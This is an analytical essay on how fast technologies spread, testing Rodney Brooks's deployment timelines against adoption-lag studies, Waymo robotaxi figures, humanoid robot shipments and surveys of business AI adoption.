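Later studies with more technologies found similar average lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, added three generations of mobile network and three green technologies, and found an average of 41 years for all 31. The average lag was 8 years for 2G networks, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G, but 23 for wind power, 37 for electric vehicles and 56 for solar power.

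The agreement between these averages is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies share a method and much of their data. Some lags also seem to depend on when record-keeping began. Fink and colleagues have usable estimates of tractor adoption for 86 countries, and at least half of those countries have the same lag of 69 years. Counted from 1892, that puts adoption in 1961, the year the UN's statistics on farm machinery begin. The 37-year lag for electric vehicles runs from a General Motors prototype of 1973 to 2010, when figures for the number of electric vehicles in use begin. Electric cars were on American roads before 1900, so an earlier invention date would have added more than seventy years.

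### Arrival is not mass adoption

An adoption lag ends at about the point where Brooks would start measuring deployment. The telephone's estimated lag in the United States is two years, which puts adoption in 1878, but it did not reach nine in ten American homes until about 1970. Electricity's lag of 20 years ends in 1902, when only a few per cent of homes had it.

The worldwide average also gives every country equal weight. Nigeria's 171-year delay in adopting steamships counts as much as America's 25-year delay, though Nigeria's has more to do with its history than with how fast shipowners took up a good product. Brooks is mostly concerned with leading countries, and his examples of slow deployment come from American computing and the streets of San Francisco. So neither the 45-year world average nor the internet's eight years is evidence against his figure of twenty years.

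Once a technology has arrived, countries differ in intensity of use, meaning how much of it they use relative to their income. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down. In an earlier version of the paper on income, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) compared steamships in Britain and Indonesia with personal computers in the United States and Vietnam. Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in steamships, while Vietnam was 11 years behind the United States in computers. But the gap in intensity was larger for computers, at about fivefold, than for steamships, at two and a half times.

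Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies have been reaching poorer countries sooner, but that these countries have fallen further behind rich ones in how intensively they use them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology at 47 per cent of the Western intensity, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. They calculate that changes in how soon and how intensively countries adopted technologies account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. How intensively people use a technology seems to matter at least as much to an economy as when it arrives, which lends some support to Brooks's distinction between deployment and economic change.

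Fink and colleagues report a reversal for mobile networks, with developing countries at 135 per cent of the rich-country intensity for 4G. However, the figures they use count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who own no phone, so they are better evidence about where companies put up masts than about use.

### The S-curve

To measure the time from early use to mass adoption, economists usually look at the share of possible users who have adopted. Zvi Griliches did this in 1957 for American farmers and hybrid maize, and found that the share follows an S-shaped curve. A few farmers try the seed, then many adopt it in quick succession, and the last holdouts take a while. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

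share = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the year in which half have adopted, and r determines how fast adoption spreads. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of exp(r) each year. That ratio is 1 to 9 at 10 per cent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.39/r years. That is 20 years if r is 0.22 and 10 years if r is 0.44.

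Suppose a product reaches 10 per cent of firms in 2026. At the slower speed, it reaches half of firms in 2036 and 90 per cent in 2046. At the faster speed, it reaches those levels in 2031 and 2036. Getting from 1 per cent to 10 per cent takes another 11 years at the slower speed, so the full spread from 1 per cent to 90 per cent takes 31 years. Brooks's twenty years could describe a fairly slow curve or a fairly fast one, depending on how many customers a product has when he considers it solidly engineered.

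The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology. A fuller version multiplies the share by a ceiling, such as 20 or 100 per cent. The curves for these two ceilings look almost the same in the early years, so early growth reveals little about how far a technology will spread. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are regularities in past data, and that people who treat them as laws end up presenting a technology's spread as inevitable.

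In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. The share of people who use a technology can't exceed 100 per cent, but the amount they use has no such limit. Nearly all American homes had electricity by 1950, so an S-curve of connected homes would have been almost flat for the next twenty years. Over that period, the average home roughly quadrupled its consumption as families bought air conditioners, freezers and clothes dryers.

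### Four technologies in American homes

American household figures are closer to what Brooks means by deployment than the worldwide lags. The table starts at about 35 per cent because reliable figures exist for all four technologies from that level up. The Census Bureau's historical statistics cover homes with telephones or electricity, while Pew Research Center surveys cover adults who use the internet or own a smartphone.

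| Technology | About 35 per cent | About 90 per cent | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1920 | 1970 | 50 |
| Electricity | 1920 | 1948 | 28 |
| Internet | 1998 | 2019 | 21 |
| Smartphone | 2011 | 2023 | 12 |

The newer technologies spread faster over this range, and the table slightly understates the difference because a family needed only one telephone, while each adult needs a smartphone. The order isn't strictly by age. The telephone is slightly older than the public power station but took nearly twice as long to spread, partly because many families gave theirs up in the Depression. The share of homes with a telephone fell from 41 per cent in 1930 to less than a third by 1933, a drop that a logistic curve can't represent.

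The internet's spread fits Brooks's estimate better than its reputation for speed suggests. Pew found that 14 per cent of American adults were online in 1995, and the share did not reach 90 per cent until 2019. Half of adults were online by about 2000, so the rise from half to 90 per cent took about 19 of those 24 years. A logistic curve through the internet's two points in the table would put adoption at 10 per cent in 1986, before the web existed. Actual adoption rose faster than that curve at the start and more slowly towards the end.

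Smartphones are harder to fit into Brooks's time scales. They are hardware, which he says takes longer than software's twenty years, yet about two-thirds of American adults had one by 2015, eight years after Apple released the iPhone. He could count from an earlier date, since business users had BlackBerrys before the iPhone and IBM sold a touchscreen phone in 1994. But smartphones probably spread so fast mainly because most adults already had a mobile phone, a contract and a habit of replacing the handset every couple of years, so they could get a smartphone as their next replacement.

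Farm seed spread quickly for much the same reason. Farmers buy seed every season and can plant a new kind with the machinery they have, whereas the owner of a factory full of shafts and belts had to scrap equipment that still worked. Iowa's farmers went from planting about 10 per cent hybrid maize to 90 per cent in around four years in the late 1930s. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, genetically modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80 per cent of the relevant cropland in the United States and five in South Africa, where approval was simpler. Most of the delay for modified crops comes before farmers can buy them, because it takes an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

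### Whether the waits are getting shorter

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell, on average, by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers. They add that it can't continue forever. The internet, invented in 1983, had an average lag of 8 years, and subtracting 4.3 years per decade would bring the lag to zero for technologies invented in about 2002, so a percentage decline makes more sense.

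Part of the shortening in lags comes from how the data were cut off. Comin and Hobijn's figures stop in 2003, and they used only series with more than ten annual observations, which excluded most countries that took up the internet after about 1993. Ninety-nine per cent of their internet lags are 11 years or less, which is about the limit that rule would set. Mobile phones and personal computers, both dated to 1973, have limits close to 20 years for the same reason. The 4G average of two years likewise comes from only the 32 countries with usable estimates. The cutoff can't explain the trend among nineteenth-century inventions, because the data cover a century or more after each of them, but it does make recent lags look shorter than they are.

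Another part comes from poor countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that with each later year of invention, a technology's lag fell by 1.22 per cent in developing economies but by only 0.68 per cent in advanced ones. Their equation for advanced economies implies a typical lag of 39 years for a technology invented in 1820, 20 years for one invented in 1920 and 10 years for one invented in 2020, so the lag halves only about once a century. The year of invention also explains only a fifth of the variation among those countries, so many technologies have lags far from these figures.

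Fink and colleagues report a much steeper decline after 1990, at 5.7 per cent a year. That figure is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G, each of which reused masts, companies and customers from the one before. Their summary also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which the only such technologies are 3G, with a lag of 7 years, and 4G, with a lag of 2.

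In the "this time is different" exchange, the reader was right that the cycles were getting shorter, but the guess of ten years for generative AI is less well supported. Ten years would be quick even for the technologies in the household table, and those figures count anyone who uses a technology at all. None of these datasets measures the delay Brooks has in mind, which is how long firms take to reorganise their work around new software.

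The trend is also much stronger for digital technologies than for physical ones. WIPO notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, because the internet and the devices were already there. Its adoption lag was therefore close to zero. Clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1 per cent of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took 60. These examples support Brooks's belief that hardware is slower than software, with the smartphone as the main exception.

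### The technologies nobody counted

Almost every technology in these datasets succeeded. Comin and Mestieri began with a database of 104 technologies and kept 25 major ones that had spread to both rich and poor countries and had good enough records. They assumed these were representative of everything invented in the period. But governments rarely collect statistics on things that few people buy. AT&T launched a video telephone service, Picturephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 and gave up on it within a few years, and national statistics don't record its adoption lag. A forecaster who applies the 41-year average to a new invention is therefore assuming the invention will succeed.

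This selection can also make the trend look steeper than it is. An invention from 1850 could take a hundred years to spread and still be included, but one from 1990 had to be widespread by about 2010, so recent inventions that spread slowly are missing. Fink and colleagues reduced the problem by adding wind, solar and electric vehicles. If they had made their list in 2000, they would probably have left out solar power, which was then 46 years old and supplied almost none of the world's electricity.

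## Robotaxis and humanoid robots in service

Brooks's main example of slow hardware is the self-driving car, which took 33 years to get from a freeway demonstration to a driverless taxi service open to the public. Deployment has been faster since then. Waymo's fleet has been doubling about once a year, but it started so small that it still does less than 0.01% of American driving. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Their makers now ship thousands every quarter, but there is little evidence so far of how many do useful work.

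### From an autobahn to fifteen cities

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk by Ernst Dickmanns, whose team in Munich had used cameras and computers to make a van drive itself along an autobahn. This was easier than driving a taxi because there was no other traffic and nobody could step into the road. Twenty years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on a disused air base in California. Cars had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers, and six of the eleven finalists finished. Brooks thinks this contest was what first made people see self-driving cars as practical. Google hired several of the competitors and started its own project in 2009. In 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars, which drove onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office.

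Turning those cars into a service took another eight years. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the public driverless rides around Phoenix, and that is probably the fairest date from which to measure deployment. Brooks's dates of 1987, 2007 and 2012 all come earlier, so they show how long the research and engineering took but show little about how slowly a finished robotaxi spreads.

Deployment can also go backwards. General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in central San Francisco that anyone with the app could use. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. GM suspended the service that autumn and closed it for good in December 2024.

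Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and in February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October. Waymo is preparing to open in London, Tokyo and Madrid, and hopes to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028.

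The essay's figure of about 4,000 Waymos licensed for San Francisco is probably too high. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives roughly 4,000 as the whole fleet in October. Bloomberg's estimates by area, which Herger (2026) reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, are a little over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Even the San Francisco estimate covers a service area about seven times the size of the city. Brooks may have meant a permit limit, but he seems more likely to have mistaken the national total for a local one.

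The correction strengthens his point, because 4,000 robotaxis would equal about 1 per cent of the roughly 400,000 cars San Franciscans own, while 1,200 equal 0.3 per cent. But these percentages understate how much Waymos drive. Waymo's cars in California averaged more than twenty rides a day each in September, and a Waymo covers about five times as many miles a year as a typical private car.

### Rides, freeways and crashes

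California's Public Utilities Commission publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy, the whole fleet gave somewhat over 600,000 rides a week. In February, one of the company's chief executives set out a path to a million a week during 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

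Growth was uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and began a gradual return at the end of July. Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June, and averaged 288,000 in July and August. Hubbard thinks the freeway pause may explain the dip. Dickmanns started on freeways, which are good for demonstrations because they are simpler than city streets. But a driverless car has less time to recover from a mistake at 65 miles an hour.

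Waymo's cars have also been driving empty more often. They covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18 per cent more than in the second, while rides fell by 3 per cent. Nearly 48 per cent of those miles had no passenger, up from 41 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the partial return to freeways left them badly spread out. If demand is the problem, rides won't grow in proportion to the number of cars Waymo adds.

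Waymo compared 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with human driving in the same five areas. It found 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury. These figures imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers over that distance and about 185 for Waymo. This is the company's own analysis and depends on its choice of human benchmark, but the gap is so large that a moderate error in the benchmark would not remove it. The distance is too short for a precise comparison of deaths, because at the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected.

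Total collisions reported to the California regulator, including light touches, also fell, from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data.

Robotaxis still have trouble with unusual situations. In January 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymos that drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company had already released new software, but it was not a total fix because each situation involving a bus is different. A company can have a very good average safety record and still face many years of work on such situations.

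### The people who help the cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo robotaxis stayed stopped at busy intersections, and soon there were enough of them to block traffic.

Waymo said three days later that its cars are designed to handle dark traffic signals and had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for staff to confirm their reading of a situation, and so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo had the cars pull over, suspended the service and returned them to their depots in waves.

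A small shortage of staff can cause such a large failure because unanswered requests accumulate. Suppose helpers can answer ten requests a minute and usually receive five. If a power cut raises the number they receive to twelve, the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits twelve minutes. A company can plan its staffing around the average only while cars need help at different times, and a power cut causes the same problem for all of them at once.

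Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was small, and that it would give cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature because there were too few people to operate it. Both descriptions could be accurate. Collisions have fallen since then, which is mild evidence that the change did no harm, but that evidence comes almost entirely from intersections with working lights.

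Waymo also relies on other people for work that ordinary taxi drivers do almost entirely themselves. Through an app called Honk, it pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs on the street, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Tow-truck drivers use the same app to find cars with bigger problems. Depot staff clean the cars and plug them in.

Brooks argues that a service with so much human help is not what companies promised when they talked about self-driving cars. A "level 4" car is usually defined as one that never needs a human to take over, as long as it stays within a set area and suitable weather. He acknowledges that Waymo's helpers don't steer but give the car instructions, such as where on the road to go. Waymo describes its service as fully autonomous, and in its account of the power cut, the car does the driving and people only confirm its choices. The definition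 supports Waymo on this point, because SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels, has since 2021 explicitly allowed a remote person to advise a driverless car, as long as nobody drives it remotely.

Brooks makes a stronger point when he says that the rate of human help matters because it will decide whether the business makes money. He reports a belief that cars call for help every few miles. In California, Hubbard found 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, which is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. These figures include only stops, so the true rate of help would be higher if cars also receive advice while moving.

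That is about 1,760 stops a day. If a helper spent five minutes on each, a fleet of over 2,000 cars would need about 147 hours of staff time a day, or eighteen eight-hour shifts. Even if the true figure were several times higher, Waymo would need far fewer helpers than a taxi company needs drivers. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so on this evidence a fleet ten times as large would need ten times as many helpers.

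Passengers still have problems with the service too. The night before he published his essay, Brooks took a Waymo that was supposed to drive him home. He spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support before it dropped him somewhere else.

### How long a growing fleet would take to matter

Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to roughly 4,000 in October 2026, a rate of about one doubling a year. The Californian figures imply that each car drives about 60,000 miles a year, so 4,000 cars would drive about 240 million miles. That is roughly one in every 14,000 of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

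Reaching 10 per cent of American driving would take about 1,375 times as many miles, or a fleet of 5.5 million cars. The time needed is

years = ln(1,375) / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

For a fleet that doubles every year, this gives 7.23/0.69, or about 10.4 years. The table also shows the results for two slower growth rates, those of Waymo's rides in California and SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | 1 per cent of US driving | 10 per cent of US driving |
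|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Waymo's fleet, May 2025 to October 2026 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent | Waymo's rides in California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 38 per cent | Falcon 9 launches, 2018 to 2026 | 2042 | 2049 |

Robotaxis would take about 16 years from the Phoenix service of 2020 to reach a tenth of American driving at the fastest rate, and 28 years at the slowest. This makes Brooks's view that hardware takes more than twenty years quite plausible, though not certain. A tenth of all driving is also a modest standard for mass adoption.

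The calculation assumes that growth never slows, that each new car is as busy as today's, and that Americans keep driving the same total distance. It leaves out Waymo's competitors and counts empty miles as driving. Counting only miles with a passenger would roughly halve Waymo's share and add about a year at the fastest growth rate.

Constant growth is the least safe of these assumptions. In the last year of doubling, Waymo would have to add more than 2.5 million cars, about a sixth of the number of new cars Americans now buy each year. Most of the cities it serves so far get little snow, though it opened in Denver in September 2026. The remaining driving includes a lot of snow and empty countryside. The supply of cars has also been a constraint. Waymo stopped taking new Jaguars from the manufacturer and now fits out vehicles with the car-parts company Magna at a plant in Arizona. Waymo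 (2025) expected the plant to build thousands of them.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. That would be a fivefold increase in fourteen months, much faster than its growth so far. But if it succeeded and then went back to doubling every year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in early 2036, only about a year sooner than in the table. Reaching that share much earlier would take several more years of exceptional growth.

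Robotaxi services also depend on continued funding. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion. Brooks thinks that if both Waymo and Amazon's Zoox failed, nobody else in the United States could raise enough money to continue, and the idea would be shelved for many years.

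### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

Fortune (2025) reported that Modar Alaoui, who organised a conference on humanoid robots in California in December 2025, compares humanoids today with self-driving cars in their early years. A museum near the venue displays a bubble-shaped driverless car that Google built in 2014, and Waymo cars now drive past the museum. The comparison gives more reason to expect that humanoids will eventually work than that they will work soon.

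Production of humanoid robots is growing faster than Waymo's fleet. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, 347 per cent more than a year earlier. Almost all of them came from China, and the quarter's shipments were about four times the size of Waymo's entire fleet. So some hardware can be produced in quantity without taking decades.

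Shipment figures don't show how many humanoids are in service, because they count robots bought for research or display along with those bought for work. Modern Robotics describes most humanoids as either research and showpiece machines or machines doing early factory and warehouse work. Hundreds were on display at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, where they boxed, made lattes and did laundry in front of crowds, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026).

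Most reports of useful work by humanoid robots come from their makers and cover single sites. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, which works out to about 200 a day over nearly a year and a half. Figure reported the same month that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts. By comparison, a Sawyer robot from Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, which had an arm but no legs, had logged 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025.

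Some people in the industry are cautious too. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Brooks has predicted that beyond 2036 the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands. In a September 2025 essay on humanoids, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Many hope robots will learn from videos of people doing tasks, but a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kinds. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person whose fingertips had been numbed took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, though she could see it clearly.

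Brooks also thinks companies are wrong to have robots learn by copying the visible movement of hands. This misses much of the skill, because people constantly adjust their grip in response to force and slipping. Deep learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and process them. He says there is no comparable tradition of recording and processing touch.

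The best recent evidence against Brooks comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains general-purpose models to control many kinds of robot. Its *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a model that can follow new instructions and do tasks absent from its training data by combining skills from other tasks. The model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data, and matched the performance of models trained specially for single tasks.

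Collecting data for each new task and each new robot would be slow and expensive. If skills carry over, improvements can spread to every robot that runs the model. The models rely mostly on cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, so their success with cloth suggests that robots can do more without a sense of touch than one would expect from Brooks's argument.

The robot's success also depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. In an early test with an air fryer, it succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After researchers spent about half an hour improving the wording, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. That is encouraging if customers can do the same, but a robot this sensitive to wording will need people to look after it, much as Waymo's cars do.

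In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. He wrote in September that there was no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that outsiders could try. In October Physical Intelligence began letting some outside developers run its models on their own robots, which should produce better evidence than videos.

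None of this yet refutes the prediction about hands. Physical Intelligence's robots mostly use simple two-fingered grippers, while Brooks is asking for hands that can find an object by feel or handle several small things at once. The results are stronger evidence against a broader claim that robots can't learn useful physical work without touch data.

### Falling robots

Falls are a separate problem that better hands won't solve. A two-legged robot has to keep moving to stay upright, and a heavy one can injure somebody if it falls. Brooks writes that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, but he presumably means its height. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, and its centre of mass is twice as high, so a fall releases about sixteen times the energy.

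Safety rules make this harder. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot may collapse when someone presses it. Rethink's robots had a circuit that used the motors as brakes so their arms would not drop onto anyone. Brooks thinks something similar may be possible for legs, but somebody would have to invent it.

Many companies are making their robots lighter, which reduces the danger. But a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, and care at home is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids. Some of Brooks's other objections are already out of date. He wrote in his January scorecard that humanoids can't get up after a fall or recharge themselves, but the Chinese company Unitree had already shown robots getting back up, and UBTech had shown one changing its own battery. These were demonstrations, so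 they weaken his claim about what the machines can do more than they weaken his doubts about how well they work in service.

Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels instead of feet and often two-fingered grippers, and he thinks companies will keep calling them humanoids. This makes the disagreement harder to settle. If ten million homes had a wheeled robot that folded laundry in 2035, Brooks could say he was right about legs and hands, while the companies could say they were right about household robots and the speed of adoption.

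## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

AI chatbots have gained more than a billion users in four years, so software can spread much faster than Brooks's twenty years if adoption only means that people use it. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. About a quarter of American firms reported using it in the autumn of 2026, and earlier survey answers suggest that most of those firms use it for only a few kinds of work. Brooks counts software as adopted only when firms reorganise their work around it. Few seem to have done so yet, and it is too early to say whether the rest will take twenty years.

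### A billion users in four years

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, the year after its release, and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI put its "collective" total at 1.2 billion a week, about one in seven people on Earth, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

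These totals measure different things, and adding them together would count many people twice. Someone who asks Gemini one question a month is in Google's total but would be missing from most weekly counts. OpenAI's "collective" may also include people who use its other products. If so, ChatGPT itself grew by less than the 50 per cent that the last two figures suggest. Even 50 per cent a year is a slowdown, because until then the number of users had doubled about every eight months.

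Even so, the twenty-year figure is too long for simple use. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and counting from then adds only two years. Brooks could more convincingly reply that these users had little to change, since they could start in a minute and stop just as easily.

ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's more specialised products for office work and programming, had over 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about 3 per cent of the company's total. The share who use OpenAI's products for work is higher, since many people do so in an ordinary chat window.

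### What the Census Bureau found

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the best count of American firms using AI. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and questions one group every two weeks. The survey covers nonfarm employers of every size.

From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent to about 10 per cent by late 2025. But a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could fairly have answered no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", so the same bakery could answer yes without changing anything. The national figure rose from 10 per cent in September to 17.3 per cent in November.

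Multiplying the old figures by a fixed amount would not make the two series comparable, because the new wording affected industries so differently. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that it raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. Manufacturers apparently had a lot of AI in their offices but little on the factory floor.

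Under the new wording, the figure stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose faster, reaching 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November, according to a table of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026).

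Between those two dates the Bureau changed the question again. The programmer Willison (2026) discovered that an executive order had led it to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question includes a note that this used to be called AI, and gives different examples. The first result under the new name was 24.2 per cent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people, though two surveys are little evidence.

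The levels before and after November 2025 aren't comparable, but the speed of growth within each series is. On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate:

rate = ln(later ratio / earlier ratio) / years

Under the old question, the ratio rose from 0.038 to 0.111 in two years, a rate of about 0.53 a year. Under the broader question, it rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in a little under eleven months, a rate of about 0.50 a year. The pace has been fairly steady, with no sign in the Census data of a stall or a surge. If that pace continued, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 90 per cent in 2033, between ten and eleven years after ChatGPT came out.

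That is about half of Brooks's minimum, but it assumes that nearly every firm will eventually want AI and that the last firms will adopt it as readily as the curve implies. Internet adoption slowed considerably before it reached 90% of American adults.

Firms have recently predicted their AI use fairly accurately. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' predictions with the results six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

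### Why other surveys give higher numbers

Allen compared the Census figure with two other surveys from late 2025. The results range from 18 to 78 per cent.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18 per cent of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI for their job | 41 per cent of workers |
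| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior leaders | Text generation with LLMs | Firms with 54 per cent of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior leaders | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | Firms with 78 per cent of workers |

Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly because of what each one counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but employ 27 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. Suppose there are nine shops with five employees each and one insurer with 455. If only the insurer uses AI, 10 per cent of the firms use it, but 91 per cent of the workers are at a firm that does.

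Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged the six latest surveys that used the AI wording and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in the size groups below 50. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Britain, where 24.3 per cent of the smallest firms and 44.4 per cent of the largest use AI.

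But firm size can't explain most of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26. Weighting firms by employment raised the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. The seven kinds of AI on the leaders' list must account for some of the rest, and the Census Bureau's two-week limit might too. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. About nine in ten businesses don't answer the Census survey, and they could use AI more or less than those that do.

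The workers' answers are also hard to reconcile with the Census data. In the working paper, firms where workers use AI for their tasks account for 41 per cent of employment, and the same share of people in the workers' survey said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used it, which is very unlikely. Perhaps the person who fills in the Census form often doesn't know what colleagues are doing. The workers' survey also runs online, so it may over-represent people who are comfortable with computers, and it includes some workers whom the business survey leaves out.

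Commercial figures are higher still. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's customers may not be representative of American firms in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the figure as 55.9 per cent and explains that any payment for an AI product during the month counts as adoption. The figure therefore includes businesses that pay for AI subscriptions they have forgotten, and leaves out those that use only free chatbots, even heavily.

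Benaich also covers a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars. A respondent at a company of 50,000 people could answer yes even if only one team regularly used AI.

### How much of the work involves AI

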